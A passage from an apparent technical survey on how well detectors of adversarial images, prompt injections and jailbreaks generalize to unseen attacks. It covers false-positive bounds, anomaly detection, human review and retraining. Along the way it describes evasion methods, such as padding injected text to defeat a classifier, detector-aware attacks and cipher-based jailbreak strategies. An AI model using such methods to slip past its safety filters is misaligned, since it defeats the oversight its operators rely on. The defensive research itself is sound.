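If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent clean cases, the upper limit on its false-positive rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. It holds because a detector with a true rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers use the same rule to limit how common a side effect could be when it never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

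Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean cases if it raises no false alarms, and about 47,000 if it raises one.

Few of the studies here tested enough benign inputs to establish a very low false-positive rate. AdvGuard raised no false alarms on roughly 1,000 benign prompts per test, but its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. In Abbasi and colleagues' matched test, the word-based logistic regression flagged none of 825 benign records, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real if one input in 10,000 were an attack. NeuroTrace raised no false alarms on 30 images, so its true rate could be 10%.

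The cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand frames of the same porch from one door camera amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent cases.

An operator with a busy service can collect enough benign inputs from live traffic. Even if only one input in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three attacks. If unnoticed, even these three could push the threshold too high, so someone should check the highest-scoring inputs by hand before using the sample to set it.

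Scoring that many cases may be slow. Ben Hmida and Khan measured 16 to 21 seconds to build the graph for one CIFAR-10 image, so processing 30,000 images one at a time would take about a week. (Another passage in the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds, which would cut this to about ten minutes.) A random forest that needs only milliseconds per image has a clear advantage.

### A checklist for published detectors

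1. **Did the researchers leave out whole attack families?** Look for a separate result for each family. Check whether a close relative of the missing attack stayed in the training set.
2. **Did they remove duplicates?** Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the 18-dataset collection were exact copies of prompts in another dataset. All were benign, so they could make the false-positive rate on a left-out dataset look better than it was.
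3. **Did they include noise controls?** Look for a separate false-positive rate on noisy, compressed and resized images or, for text, on harmless prompts that mention attacks.
4. **What was the class balance?** Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the share of attacks in the test set. Readers can put the reported recall and false-positive rate into the precision formula with their own estimate of how common attacks are.
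5. **What was the recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate?** The paper should state how many clean cases the rate rests on, and whether the researchers set the threshold before scoring the test attacks.
6. **Did they test a detector-aware attacker?** Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined did so, and Ben Hmida and Khan leave it to future work. Even a crude change can be enough. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried each attack, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, though they did not test whether the padded attacks would still fool the agent.

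## Why detectors miss attacks absent from their training labels

A supervised detector learns a boundary between the labelled attacks and labelled benign cases in its training set. It also classifies inputs unlike any in that set, but training doesn't check whether those classifications are correct. Whether the detector catches a new kind of attack therefore depends on which side of the boundary the attack's features happen to fall on.

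### Beyond the labelled cases

A new attack can have feature values similar to those of clean cases. For example, we can add an unseen attack, U, to the eight invented cases used earlier to build a decision tree and an SVM. U makes smooth changes, so its high-frequency energy is 0.20, and it leads the target model to a confident wrong answer, so the model's confidence is 0.90. U is therefore halfway between the clean cases A and C.

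The tree flags a case only if its energy is above 0.5 or its confidence is 0.6 or lower, so it gives U a score of 0. For the SVM, U's kernel value is 0.961 with the clean case D and 0.595 with each of the attacks G and H. Its score is

$$f(U) = 3.21\times 0.595 + 3.21\times 0.595 - 6.42\times 0.961 + 0.76 = -1.59$$

A score below −1 is outside the margin on the clean side, so it gives no sign that the SVM's classification may be wrong. Switching to another classifier wouldn't help, because any boundary that catches U would also flag clean images with the same measurements. The defender needs a new feature that separates U from those images.

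An attack can also have feature values far from those of every training case. Energy can't exceed 1 in this example, but many real features, such as distances, have no upper limit. The table shows what would happen if energy could keep rising while confidence stayed at 0.90.

| Energy | Tree score | SVM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −1.59 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 1.50 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 2.00 | 1 | 0.85 |
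| 3.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.76 |

The tree's only split on energy is at 0.5, so it gives the same score at 0.9 as at 300. A random forest averages many trees, so its score also stops changing once a feature has passed its last split in every tree. The SVM's score changes for longer, but each kernel value shrinks towards 0 as the input moves away from the support vectors. Eventually only the constant *b* (0.76 here) is left, and the verdict no longer depends on the input.

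Both classifiers happen to be right about these distant attacks. But the sign of *b* depends on how the training cases were arranged, and those cases contain no information about distant inputs. If all eight labels were swapped, *b* would be −0.76 and the SVM would classify any sufficiently distant input as clean. A forest makes a similar mistake when a new attack moves a feature in the opposite direction from the training attacks. If every training attack lowered the model's confidence, the forest will classify inputs with unusually high confidence as clean, however extreme.

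### Random forests trained on easy attacks

RAID, the random forest that Eniser and colleagues built, shows how large the drop can be on real images. To choose its features, they ran clean and attacked images through the target model and compared each neuron's average activation on the two sets. They discarded the half whose averages differed least, then picked 64 of the rest at random as the forest's inputs. They repeated each experiment eight times with different random choices and averaged the results.

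The attacks fall into three groups according to the norm that limits the perturbation: L-infinity (FGSM, BIM and PGD), L2 (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) and L0 (JSMA only). The table shows the random forest's AUC by training and test group. A result is a matched test when the two groups are the same.

| Images | Trained on | Tested on L-infinity | Tested on L2 | Tested on L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
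| Handwritten digits | L-infinity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits | L2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | L0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

(The paper's detailed CIFAR-10 results for the L-infinity group seem to be copied from the digits, but its results for PGD and FGSM separately also give an AUC of 1.00.)

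On CIFAR-10, the forest trained on L-infinity attacks was perfect in the matched test but little better than guessing on the other two groups. When Eniser and colleagues trained the forest on just one of FGSM, BIM and PGD, however, its AUC on the other two was still 1.00. Someone who held out PGD but kept BIM in the training set would therefore have missed the failure and concluded that the detector generalises very well.

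With an AUC of 0.54, the forest barely ranked the L2 images above the clean ones, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the failure. The likely cause is that a tree stops splitting once it has separated the classes in its training data. These L-infinity attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which shifts many activations substantially. A tree that can separate such images from clean ones in a few splits never learns to use smaller differences.

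The same thing happens in the eight-case example if H is left out of training. A single split at an energy of 0.5 then separates the remaining attacks from the clean cases, so the tree stops without using confidence. H gets a score of 0, the same as C and D, so no threshold can separate H from them.

Training on L2 attacks works much better because they are closer to the clean images. The boundary therefore has to pass close to the clean images too, and attacks that make larger changes tend to fall beyond it. The forest trained on L2 attacks even had a higher AUC on L-infinity attacks (0.95) than on L2 attacks (0.90). Eniser and colleagues conclude that training on stronger (harder to detect) attacks generalises to weaker ones.

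Even so, training on one hard attack doesn't replace training on the others. On CIFAR-10, a forest trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 0.86 on Carlini–Wagner, and a forest trained on Carlini–Wagner had the same AUC on DeepFool. When the training and test attacks matched, the AUC was 0.91 for each. A forest trained on JSMA did worse, with an AUC of only 0.73 on the L-infinity group, the easiest to detect.

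Training on all six attacks covers the gaps but produces many false positives. This forest caught 99% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but it also had the 34% false-positive rate mentioned earlier. The shortage of clean images in its training set explains only part of that rate. With nearly equal classes, a forest trained and tested on DeepFool alone flagged 20% of clean images, and one trained and tested on Carlini–Wagner flagged 24%. For PGD the figure was close to zero. The L2 attacks evidently overlap with clean images in these 64 activations, so a boundary that catches most of them also flags some clean images.

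### When an attack moves a feature the other way

A detector can also rank images from a new attack as safer than clean images. Ma and colleagues found an extreme case with dropout uncertainty. They ran each image through the target model 50 times, randomly switching off half of the units in certain layers each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. A logistic regression then used this one number to label the image.

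They trained the regression on FGM, a one-step attack of the same kind as FGSM, and tested it on four other attacks on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with their own feature, LID, which measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced inside the model. Two of the four attacks were versions of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, while BIM-b always runs for 50 steps. The table compares the AUCs with those from matched tests.

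| Test attack | Dropout uncertainty, matched | Dropout uncertainty, trained on FGM | LID, matched | LID, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM-a | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| BIM-b | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| JSMA | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

The two AUCs for dropout uncertainty on BIM-b add up to almost exactly 1. A logistic regression with a single feature can only rank images from low to high or from high to low, and training on FGM produced the wrong order for BIM-b.

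FGM images usually lie near the model's decision boundary, where switching off some units can change the answer. The regression therefore learned to associate high uncertainty with an attack. BIM-b keeps altering an image after the model has misclassified it, pushing it deep into the wrong class, where the answer is more stable than it is for a clean image. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 4% of BIM-b images had higher uncertainty than normal images, compared with at least 74.7% for every other attack. Dropout uncertainty separates BIM-b images from clean ones extremely well, but a defender needs examples of BIM-b to know that low uncertainty indicates this attack.

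Methods other than trained classifiers can have this problem too. Eniser and colleagues tested mMutant, which makes small random changes to the target model and counts how often its answer for an image changes. The method relies on attacked images having unstable answers. Carlini–Wagner images did, and mMutant detected them slightly better than their random forest did on CIFAR-10. The model usually classified PGD images with about 99% confidence, and mMutant's AUC on those images was 0.12.

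LID held up better because both kinds of BIM image move it in the same direction. Ma and colleagues argue that normal images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the model's feature space. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually pushes the image off that surface. The image's neighbours then spread out in more directions, and LID rises. The regression trained on FGM had an AUC of 0.824 on FGM itself, lower than on three of the four unfamiliar attacks.

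But LID's recall depends on the attack's confidence setting. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied this setting for the Carlini–Wagner attack. A higher setting makes the attack continue until the model prefers the wrong label by a wider margin. Even though they trained and tested a separate detector at each setting, recall on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at a setting of 0 to 43% at a setting of 20.

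They then trained a detector on five settings at once. Recall at a setting of 0 fell from 89% to 45%, and at the highest settings it barely changed. One possible reason is that the straight boundary of a logistic regression cannot fit both gentle and forceful versions of an attack. More varied labels therefore help only if the features and the classifier can accommodate the variety.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images using a different model from the one the detector protected. They used the EAD attack, which limits both the sum of all pixel changes and their L2 size. At the highest confidence setting, about 98% of the handwritten digits fooled the protected model, and the detector caught only about 31% of those, as calculated from the paper's figures. On CIFAR-10, about 31% of the images fooled the model, and the detector caught about 37% of those. The detector had been trained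 on the same attack at the same setting, but its adversarial training images had all been made using the protected model.

### Detectors that do catch new attacks

Two detectors from 2026 did much better on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes one for CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The researchers scored each image against 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and computed 43 features from the scores. These include how the matches are spread across subjects, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network used these features to classify each image.

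The network trained on PGD and faced four other attacks. The table gives the range of AUCs across three datasets and three CLIP-style models.

| Unseen attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.922–0.998 |
| MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum | 0.924–0.995 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.904–0.987 |
| Flow, which bends the image slightly | 0.901–0.966 |

AutoAttack and MI-FGSM are closely related to PGD, so Carlini–Wagner and Flow are more informative tests. Flow is especially different because it moves parts of the image instead of adding a pattern to the pixels. An AUC of at least 0.90 on both attacks, in every combination of dataset and model, is strong evidence that a supervised detector can generalize beyond its training attack.

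Some of these tests were easy, however. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ViT-B/16's confidence in its top label detected all four unseen attacks better than the trained network did, with AUCs above 0.99. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the network was clearly better for the same model, with AUCs between 0.923 and 0.985, compared with 0.626 to 0.882 for confidence.

The paper reports only AUCs for the unseen attacks, so it is hard to tell how many an operator would catch. In a matched test on PGD, a simpler version of the detector with an AUC of 0.947 caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. At an AUC of 0.90, the full detector could easily catch fewer.

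The other detector, from *Provable Adversarial Detection*, is a radial SVM whose six features compare two descriptions of the same image. One is the target model's activations, and the other is a copy of the image in which each pixel value is rounded up or down to a nearby prime number, with a secret key determining the direction. An attack moves the activations towards those of images in the wrong class but changes the rounded copy much less. The features measure this mismatch by comparing the image's neighbours under the two descriptions.

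The researchers trained the SVM on FGSM and PGD and tested it on four other attacks on CIFAR-10: Carlini–Wagner; Square, which changes square blocks of pixels; a spatial attack, which moves or rotates the image; and a visible patch. The table also shows two existing detectors. Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after smoothing the image, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations are from those of clean images.

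| Unseen attack | SVM recall | SVM accuracy | Feature squeezing accuracy | Mahalanobis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 97.5% | 90% | 71% |
| Square | 98% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 88% |
| Spatial | 99% | 95.5% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Patch | 100% | 95% | 89.5% | 91% |

The SVM missed almost no attacked images. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the figures imply that it flagged 5–11% of clean images, so most of its errors were false alarms. The results are also consistent with a test on only about 100 images of each kind.

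The comparison with other detectors is less one-sided than the paper suggests. Feature squeezing beat the SVM on the Square attack and never trailed it by more than 7.5 percentage points. A third detector, MetaDetect, scored about 49% on every unseen attack, but this is not evidence of poor transfer because it was also close to guessing in the paper's main tests.

These images may also have been easier than those in the main tests. Feature squeezing's threshold depends only on clean images, so changing the training attacks shouldn't affect its results. Yet its accuracy on patches was 67.8% in the main tests and 89.5% here. Easier images may have helped the SVM too.

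### What makes a feature transfer

A feature is most likely to transfer if it measures something every attack has to do. To fool an image classifier without a person noticing, an attacker has to change the model's answer a lot while changing the image very little. Doing so creates a mismatch between the activations and the image, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Dropout uncertainty depends instead on where the algorithm stops, which differs even between two versions of BIM.

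The SVM's results on Gaussian blur fit this explanation. In the paper's main tests, the SVM caught only 73% of blurred images, compared with at least 94% of images from every other attack. Blurring changes the whole image, so the activations and the rounded copy shift together and the mismatch stays small.

The explanation is probably incomplete. Rounding pixel values to evenly spaced levels also absorbs small changes, so it should produce a similar mismatch. But when the researchers tried it, accuracy on a mixture of attacks fell from 94% to 62%. They take this as evidence that prime rounding is essential, but the experiment doesn't show why.

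The most useful addition to the response-profile detector's basic features was stability under small shifts, blurs and contrast changes, which raised recall on PGD from 74% to 88% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers measured this gain only on PGD, the attack used in training, so it isn't clear whether stability also explains the good results on other attacks.

The direction in which an attack shifts a feature matters as much as the size of the shift. A defender with several simulated attack families can calculate whether each one raises or lowers the feature compared with clean images. If the direction differs between known families, it may well differ for an unknown one, and a high AUC in matched tests won't rule this out.

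Performance on unfamiliar attacks also depends on which attacks the detector was trained on. RAID did best after training on those hardest to tell from clean images. Results from other kinds of detector are consistent with these findings. FeatureLens still ranked most unfamiliar images correctly, MNTD recognised new triggers after training on thousands of random ones, and prompt classifiers lost recall on new datasets when they had learned the phrasing of old ones.

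### The same test on network attacks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a similar test on four classifiers that detect intrusions in records of network traffic. Zaro trained them on six attack families and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign traffic. All four caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks. When Zaro left one family at a time out of training, average recall fell to 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost and about 25% for two neural networks. XGBoost caught only 10% of port scans when it had not trained on them, despite an AUC of 0.949. The forest's recall on port scans was above 80% in two runs and below 26% in three others, although the runs differed only in their random choices. The forest and XGBoost both still caught 99.7% of familiar attacks after small changes to those attacks, so a detector that withstands variations on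 known attacks may still miss a new family.

### What it would take to catch every attack

Testing a detector on more attack families can reveal more gaps, but it can't show that none are left. The ideal image detector would catch every harmful change below a certain size, whatever method produced it. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such a detector could be used to solve another hard problem, building a classifier that small changes can't fool.

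The proof treats the target model and its detector as a pair. For a clean image *x*, the pair is robust at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly without an alarm and, for every image within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses this pair to build a new classifier that always gives a label. For any image *z*, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *z*. If there is no alarm, return the model's label.
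2. If there is an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of *z* for one that raises no alarm, and return the model's label for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed *x* into *z*, moving it by at most ε/2. If *z* raises no alarm, its label is correct, because *z* is within ε of *x*. If it does raise an alarm, the search is certain to succeed, since *x* itself is close enough and raises no alarm. The search may find some other image *x′* first, but

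$$d(x,x') \le d(x,z) + d(z,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where *d* is the distance between two images. So *x′* is also within ε of *x*, and its label is correct as well. The new classifier therefore gives the right answer for every image within ε/2 of *x*. If the original pair is robust at a distance of 8/255 for 90% of clean images, the new classifier is robust at 4/255 for at least 90% of them.

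The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it applies to L0, L2 and L-infinity limits. It also doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it holds whether the detector is a random forest, an SVM or a large neural network.

The search in step 2 would make the new classifier useless in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at a distance of 4/255 each can take up to nine levels, so there could be as many as 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical defence, and it doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible.

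Readers can check a paper's claim of robust detection at some distance by comparing it with the best robust classifiers at half that distance. Tramèr did this for more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of the claims implied robustness far beyond that of any known classifier. Those detectors could in theory have been a breakthrough, since the implied classifiers would be too slow to build and test. It is more likely that the detectors weren't tested against the attacks that would have beaten them.

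The theorem doesn't conflict with the good results from 2026, because catching nearly all the images from four unfamiliar attacks is much easier than catching every possible change within a limit. Attackers who take a detector into account usually reduce its recall further.

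## Covering attacks the labels leave out

A defender can label more kinds of attacks in the training data, add an anomaly detector, send unfamiliar cases to a person, or retrain quickly once a new attack appears. More labels help most with attacks that resemble known ones. Anomaly detectors and human reviewers can catch attacks that resemble nothing in the training set, but they produce more false alarms and take more staff time. Retraining adds few false alarms if done well, but it can start only after someone notices the attack.

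### Training on more families and strengths

A defender with limited resources should simulate faint attacks before adding more strong ones. Eniser and colleagues' random forest did well when trained on L2 attacks and tested on the cruder L-infinity attacks, but very badly when trained on L-infinity attacks and tested on L2 attacks.

More examples of the same kind of attack help much less than examples of new kinds. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks and retrained it weekly on ten months of prompts. It caught 99.7% of the human-written jailbreaks in that collection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then tested it on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text to add to a harmful request. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught only 14% of those from GCG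 and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

Training on a wider range of labeled attacks can also make a detector worse. Training on several attack strengths lowered the LID detector's recall on low-strength Carlini–Wagner images, and training on all six attacks raised RAID's false-positive rate. A defender can check for both problems by adding attack families to the training set one at a time and measuring recall on a left-out family and the false-positive rate after each addition. If recall stops rising, the detector needs better features or a different remedy.

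### One-class SVM

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, adapted the SVM to data without labels. Their one-class SVM draws a boundary around the benign training cases and treats everything outside it as an anomaly. The score is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i,x)-\rho$$

where *K* is the kernel, the weights αᵢ are positive only for the support vectors, and ρ is how much similarity a case needs to count as normal. A negative score raises an alarm. The main setting, ν, limits the share of training cases that may fall outside the boundary. According to scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, it corresponds to the chance that a new but normal case falls outside too.

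The four clean cases from the earlier example, A to D, are enough to fit a one-class SVM. With γ = 10 and ν = 0.25, the support vectors are A (weight 0.48), C (0.10) and D (0.42), and ρ is 0.80.

| New case | Energy | Confidence | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, an attack | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.68 | Caught |
| An attack with extreme energy | 300 | 0.90 | −0.80 | Caught |
| A harmless grainy photograph | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.57 | False alarm |
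| U, the smooth attack | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.07 | Missed |

The one-class SVM detects H without training on any attack examples. It also handles inputs far from the training data more sensibly than an ordinary SVM, because its score for them approaches −ρ and it always flags them.

However, U still gets through, because an anomaly detector can't make up for a missing feature either.

### Isolation forest

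Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, took a different approach. Instead of modelling normal cases, they measured how easily random cuts separate a case from the others:

1. Draw a random sample of the training cases.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a random threshold between its lowest and highest values in the group.
3. Split the group there, and keep splitting until each case is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
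4. Grow many such trees and count how many cuts a new case passes through in each.

An unusual case tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while a case in a crowd needs many. The score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where *h̄*(*x*) is the average number of cuts and *c*(*n*) is the number expected for a sample of *n* cases. The default settings in Weka's *IsolationForest* are 100 trees with 256 cases each, and *c*(256) is about 10.2. A case that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

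The choice between a one-class SVM and an isolation forest depends partly on how clean the training data are. According to scikit-learn's documentation, a one-class SVM may fit any outliers in its training set, so it suits data that someone has checked for attacks. An isolation forest is a safer choice for raw logs that may contain a few attacks, and it doesn't need feature scaling. But because it picks features at random, it can miss an attack that shows up in only one of 50 features.

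### Two label-free detectors from 2026

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for adversarial images that needs neither attack labels nor access to the target model. It uses CLIP to score an image against ten captions such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector computes these scores for 200 clean images, puts them on a common scale, and finds the weighted combination that varies most among those images. It then uses that combination to give each new image a single score.

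The table shows the AUC on attacks against four target models.

| Target model | PGD | AutoAttack | Square | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

Like many supervised detectors, the CLIP-based detector is weak against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. These attacks make small changes that tend to follow the edges in the picture, whereas the other attacks add something closer to random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. A detector built on captions about noise may also flag grainy photographs, so an operator should test it on them.

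The design used some attack examples. Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by how well they worked on a validation set, and used images from attacks on DeiT-Small to decide how to combine the scores. The results of that selection test are identical to the DeiT-Small row above, so the other three rows are fairer evidence.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, judge a window of queries instead of a single input. Their test asks whether the window could have come from the same source as a set of clean images. One of its two measurements is how spread out the target model's internal features are. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of *m* images is

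$$V=1-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}K(x_i,x_j)$$

or one minus the average similarity between pairs. The other measurement is how much each image's features move when random noise is added. To set the threshold, the test pools the clean images with the window, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and recalculates the difference each time. The window raises an alarm if its difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per window.

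The next table shows how often the test flagged windows of 50 CIFAR-10 images, with PGD changes of up to 4/255.

| Attacks in the window | Both measurements | Spread alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 (false alarms) | 3.8% | 6.0% |

Spread alone was better than the combined test at finding a few attacks among clean images, but it was much easier to evade. When all ten images in a window came from an attacker who knew about the detector, spread alone flagged 18.6% of the windows and the combined test flagged 81.8%. With 20 images, the combined test flagged 99.8%.

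This kind of test suits bursts of attack queries, such as one account searching for an adversarial image. It is little use against isolated attacks, because if one query in 10,000 is an attack, hardly any window of 50 queries contains even two. A service with a million queries would have 20,000 windows and around 1,000 false alarms, and an alarm doesn't identify which query is suspicious. Harmless changes in traffic can also trigger alarms.

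### Sending unfamiliar cases to a person

A two-class detector has to call every input an attack or benign, even one that resembles neither. The operator can add a third answer, "unfamiliar", and send those cases to a reviewer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, did this for prompts by measuring the distance from each prompt's features *f*(*x*) to the average of each known class *c*:

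$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

where μ_c is the class average and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. If the prompt is too far from both the safe and the unsafe class, the detector marks it as unfamiliar. It marked 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks this way, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked were jailbreaks. It wasn't a pure anomaly detector, because its training included some jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts.

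A defender may also want to know whether a series of attacks comes from a known method. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each prompt with stored examples from every known attack source. For source *k*, with *n* stored examples,

$$p_k=\frac{1+\#\{\text{examples at least as far from the source as the prompt}\}}{n+1}$$

If two of 99 stored examples are at least that far away, *p* is 3/100, so the source is an unlikely explanation. One version of the monitor averages −log *p* for each source over the last ten prompts and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting source. It raises an alarm if this lowest average stays high for three prompts in a row.

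That version detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source, and another that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on 1,835 series from a single known source. The monitor did best on methods far from all the known ones, and the correlation between distance and detection rate was 0.98. It may miss an attack that closely resembles a known source, but wider labels have the best chance of covering such an attack. The experiments used streams of attack prompts, so an operator with mostly harmless traffic would have to filter it first or treat benign prompts as another known source.

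Reviewing every unfamiliar input to a busy service would take too much time, and most of them will be harmless. An operator could hold only the requests that might do serious harm, let the others through and have someone check a sample of those afterwards.

### Retraining after a new attack

Once a reviewer has confirmed a new attack, the defender has one labelled example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection one example can give. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or hiding it in a programming task. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy by applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The variants and a set of ordinary prompts became the new training data.

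Peng and colleagues' best method fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a language model that screens prompts. It cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used strategies seen in training, and by 93.6% when the strategies were altered. In one example of an altered strategy, the defence trained on a Caesar cipher and character codes, then faced Morse code. The researchers set the threshold for refusing prompts so that the share refused stayed the same as before.

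About 12% of attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned model when it was trained with only the original examples repeated, compared with 1.3% when it was trained with all the generated variants. The variants helped a logistic regression on embeddings less, roughly halving the share of attacks that succeeded, and it lost more of its protection when the attack strategy changed. A defender using a simple classifier should therefore expect less protection from a single example.

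All the altered attacks were variants of a strategy the defence had already been exposed to, so the 93.6% is weak evidence of how it would handle entirely new ones. Fast retraining also lets the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues consider it inadequate on its own when one harmful answer could cause substantial damage. It works better when attackers need many exchanges, or when they try out a jailbreak on minor requests first.

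AdaptiveGuard retrains on the prompts it marks as unfamiliar. It reached its best protection against a new attack after a median of two updates, though one attack took 38. Updating without a human check is risky because an unfamiliar prompt may just come from a customer writing in an unusual format.

### Combining two detectors

Suppose 80% of attacks come from known families, of which a classifier catches 98%, and 20% come from new families, of which it catches 10%. Its overall recall is

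$$0.8\times 0.98+0.2\times 0.10=80.4\%$$

The defender adds an anomaly detector with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and raises an alarm if either detector fires. If their errors are independent, the anomaly detector catches half of the 19.6% that the classifier misses:

$$\text{recall}=1-(1-0.804)(1-0.50)=90.2\%$$

The classifier's own false-positive rate is 1%, so the combined rate is

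$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.005)\approx 1.5\%$$

Most of the gain comes from new attack families, where recall rises from 10% to 55%. For a service that receives 100 attacks among a million inputs, the second detector catches about ten more attacks and adds roughly 4,950 false alarms.

Real detectors are rarely independent, because some attacks are harder for all detectors to catch. A faint DeepFool perturbation barely changes an image's pixels or the model's activations, so detectors based on either may miss it. If the anomaly detector catches 50% of all attacks but only 10% of those the classifier misses, combined recall is 82.4% instead of 90.2%. The false-positive rate may still rise to 1.5%.

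Piet and colleagues' second detector, an "active monitor", tests what a prompt does instead of how it is written. When the target model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak. It needs no jailbreak labels, and it caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had drawn harmful answers.

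The monitor caught 95.9% of all jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, but only 75% of those that the retrained classifier had missed. The two detectors tended to miss the same prompts, even though they work on different principles. Adding the monitor raised the classifier's recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain is small because most of the jailbreaks in that test resembled earlier ones. The monitor's results on GCG and AutoDAN better indicate what it adds against new families.

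Qian and colleagues also tested an alarm that goes off when either Prompt Guard 2 or one of their monitors flags a prompt. In attack streams that switched to a new source, Prompt Guard 2 alone blocked 30.4% of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. Adding the monitors raised this to 37–40%, but also sent another 12–16% of the prompts to stricter review. These figures assume that the review always prevents the harmful answer.

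A defender choosing a second detector should measure its recall on the attacks the first one misses, using attack families left out of training. The second detector's overall recall can be misleading.

### Keeping the detector current

A detector that is never retrained can miss more attacks over time. When Piet and colleagues trained one on only the first month of their data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining prevented this, even though the detector labeled its own training data after the first month.

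Self-labelling worked only under favourable conditions. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining. Self-labelling also failed when only a final classification layer was trained on top of a fixed language model, the set-up closest to logistic regression on activations. There, retraining with self-labelled data lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while retraining with human labels raised it to 99.9%. Operators of simple classifiers should probably plan for some human labelling.

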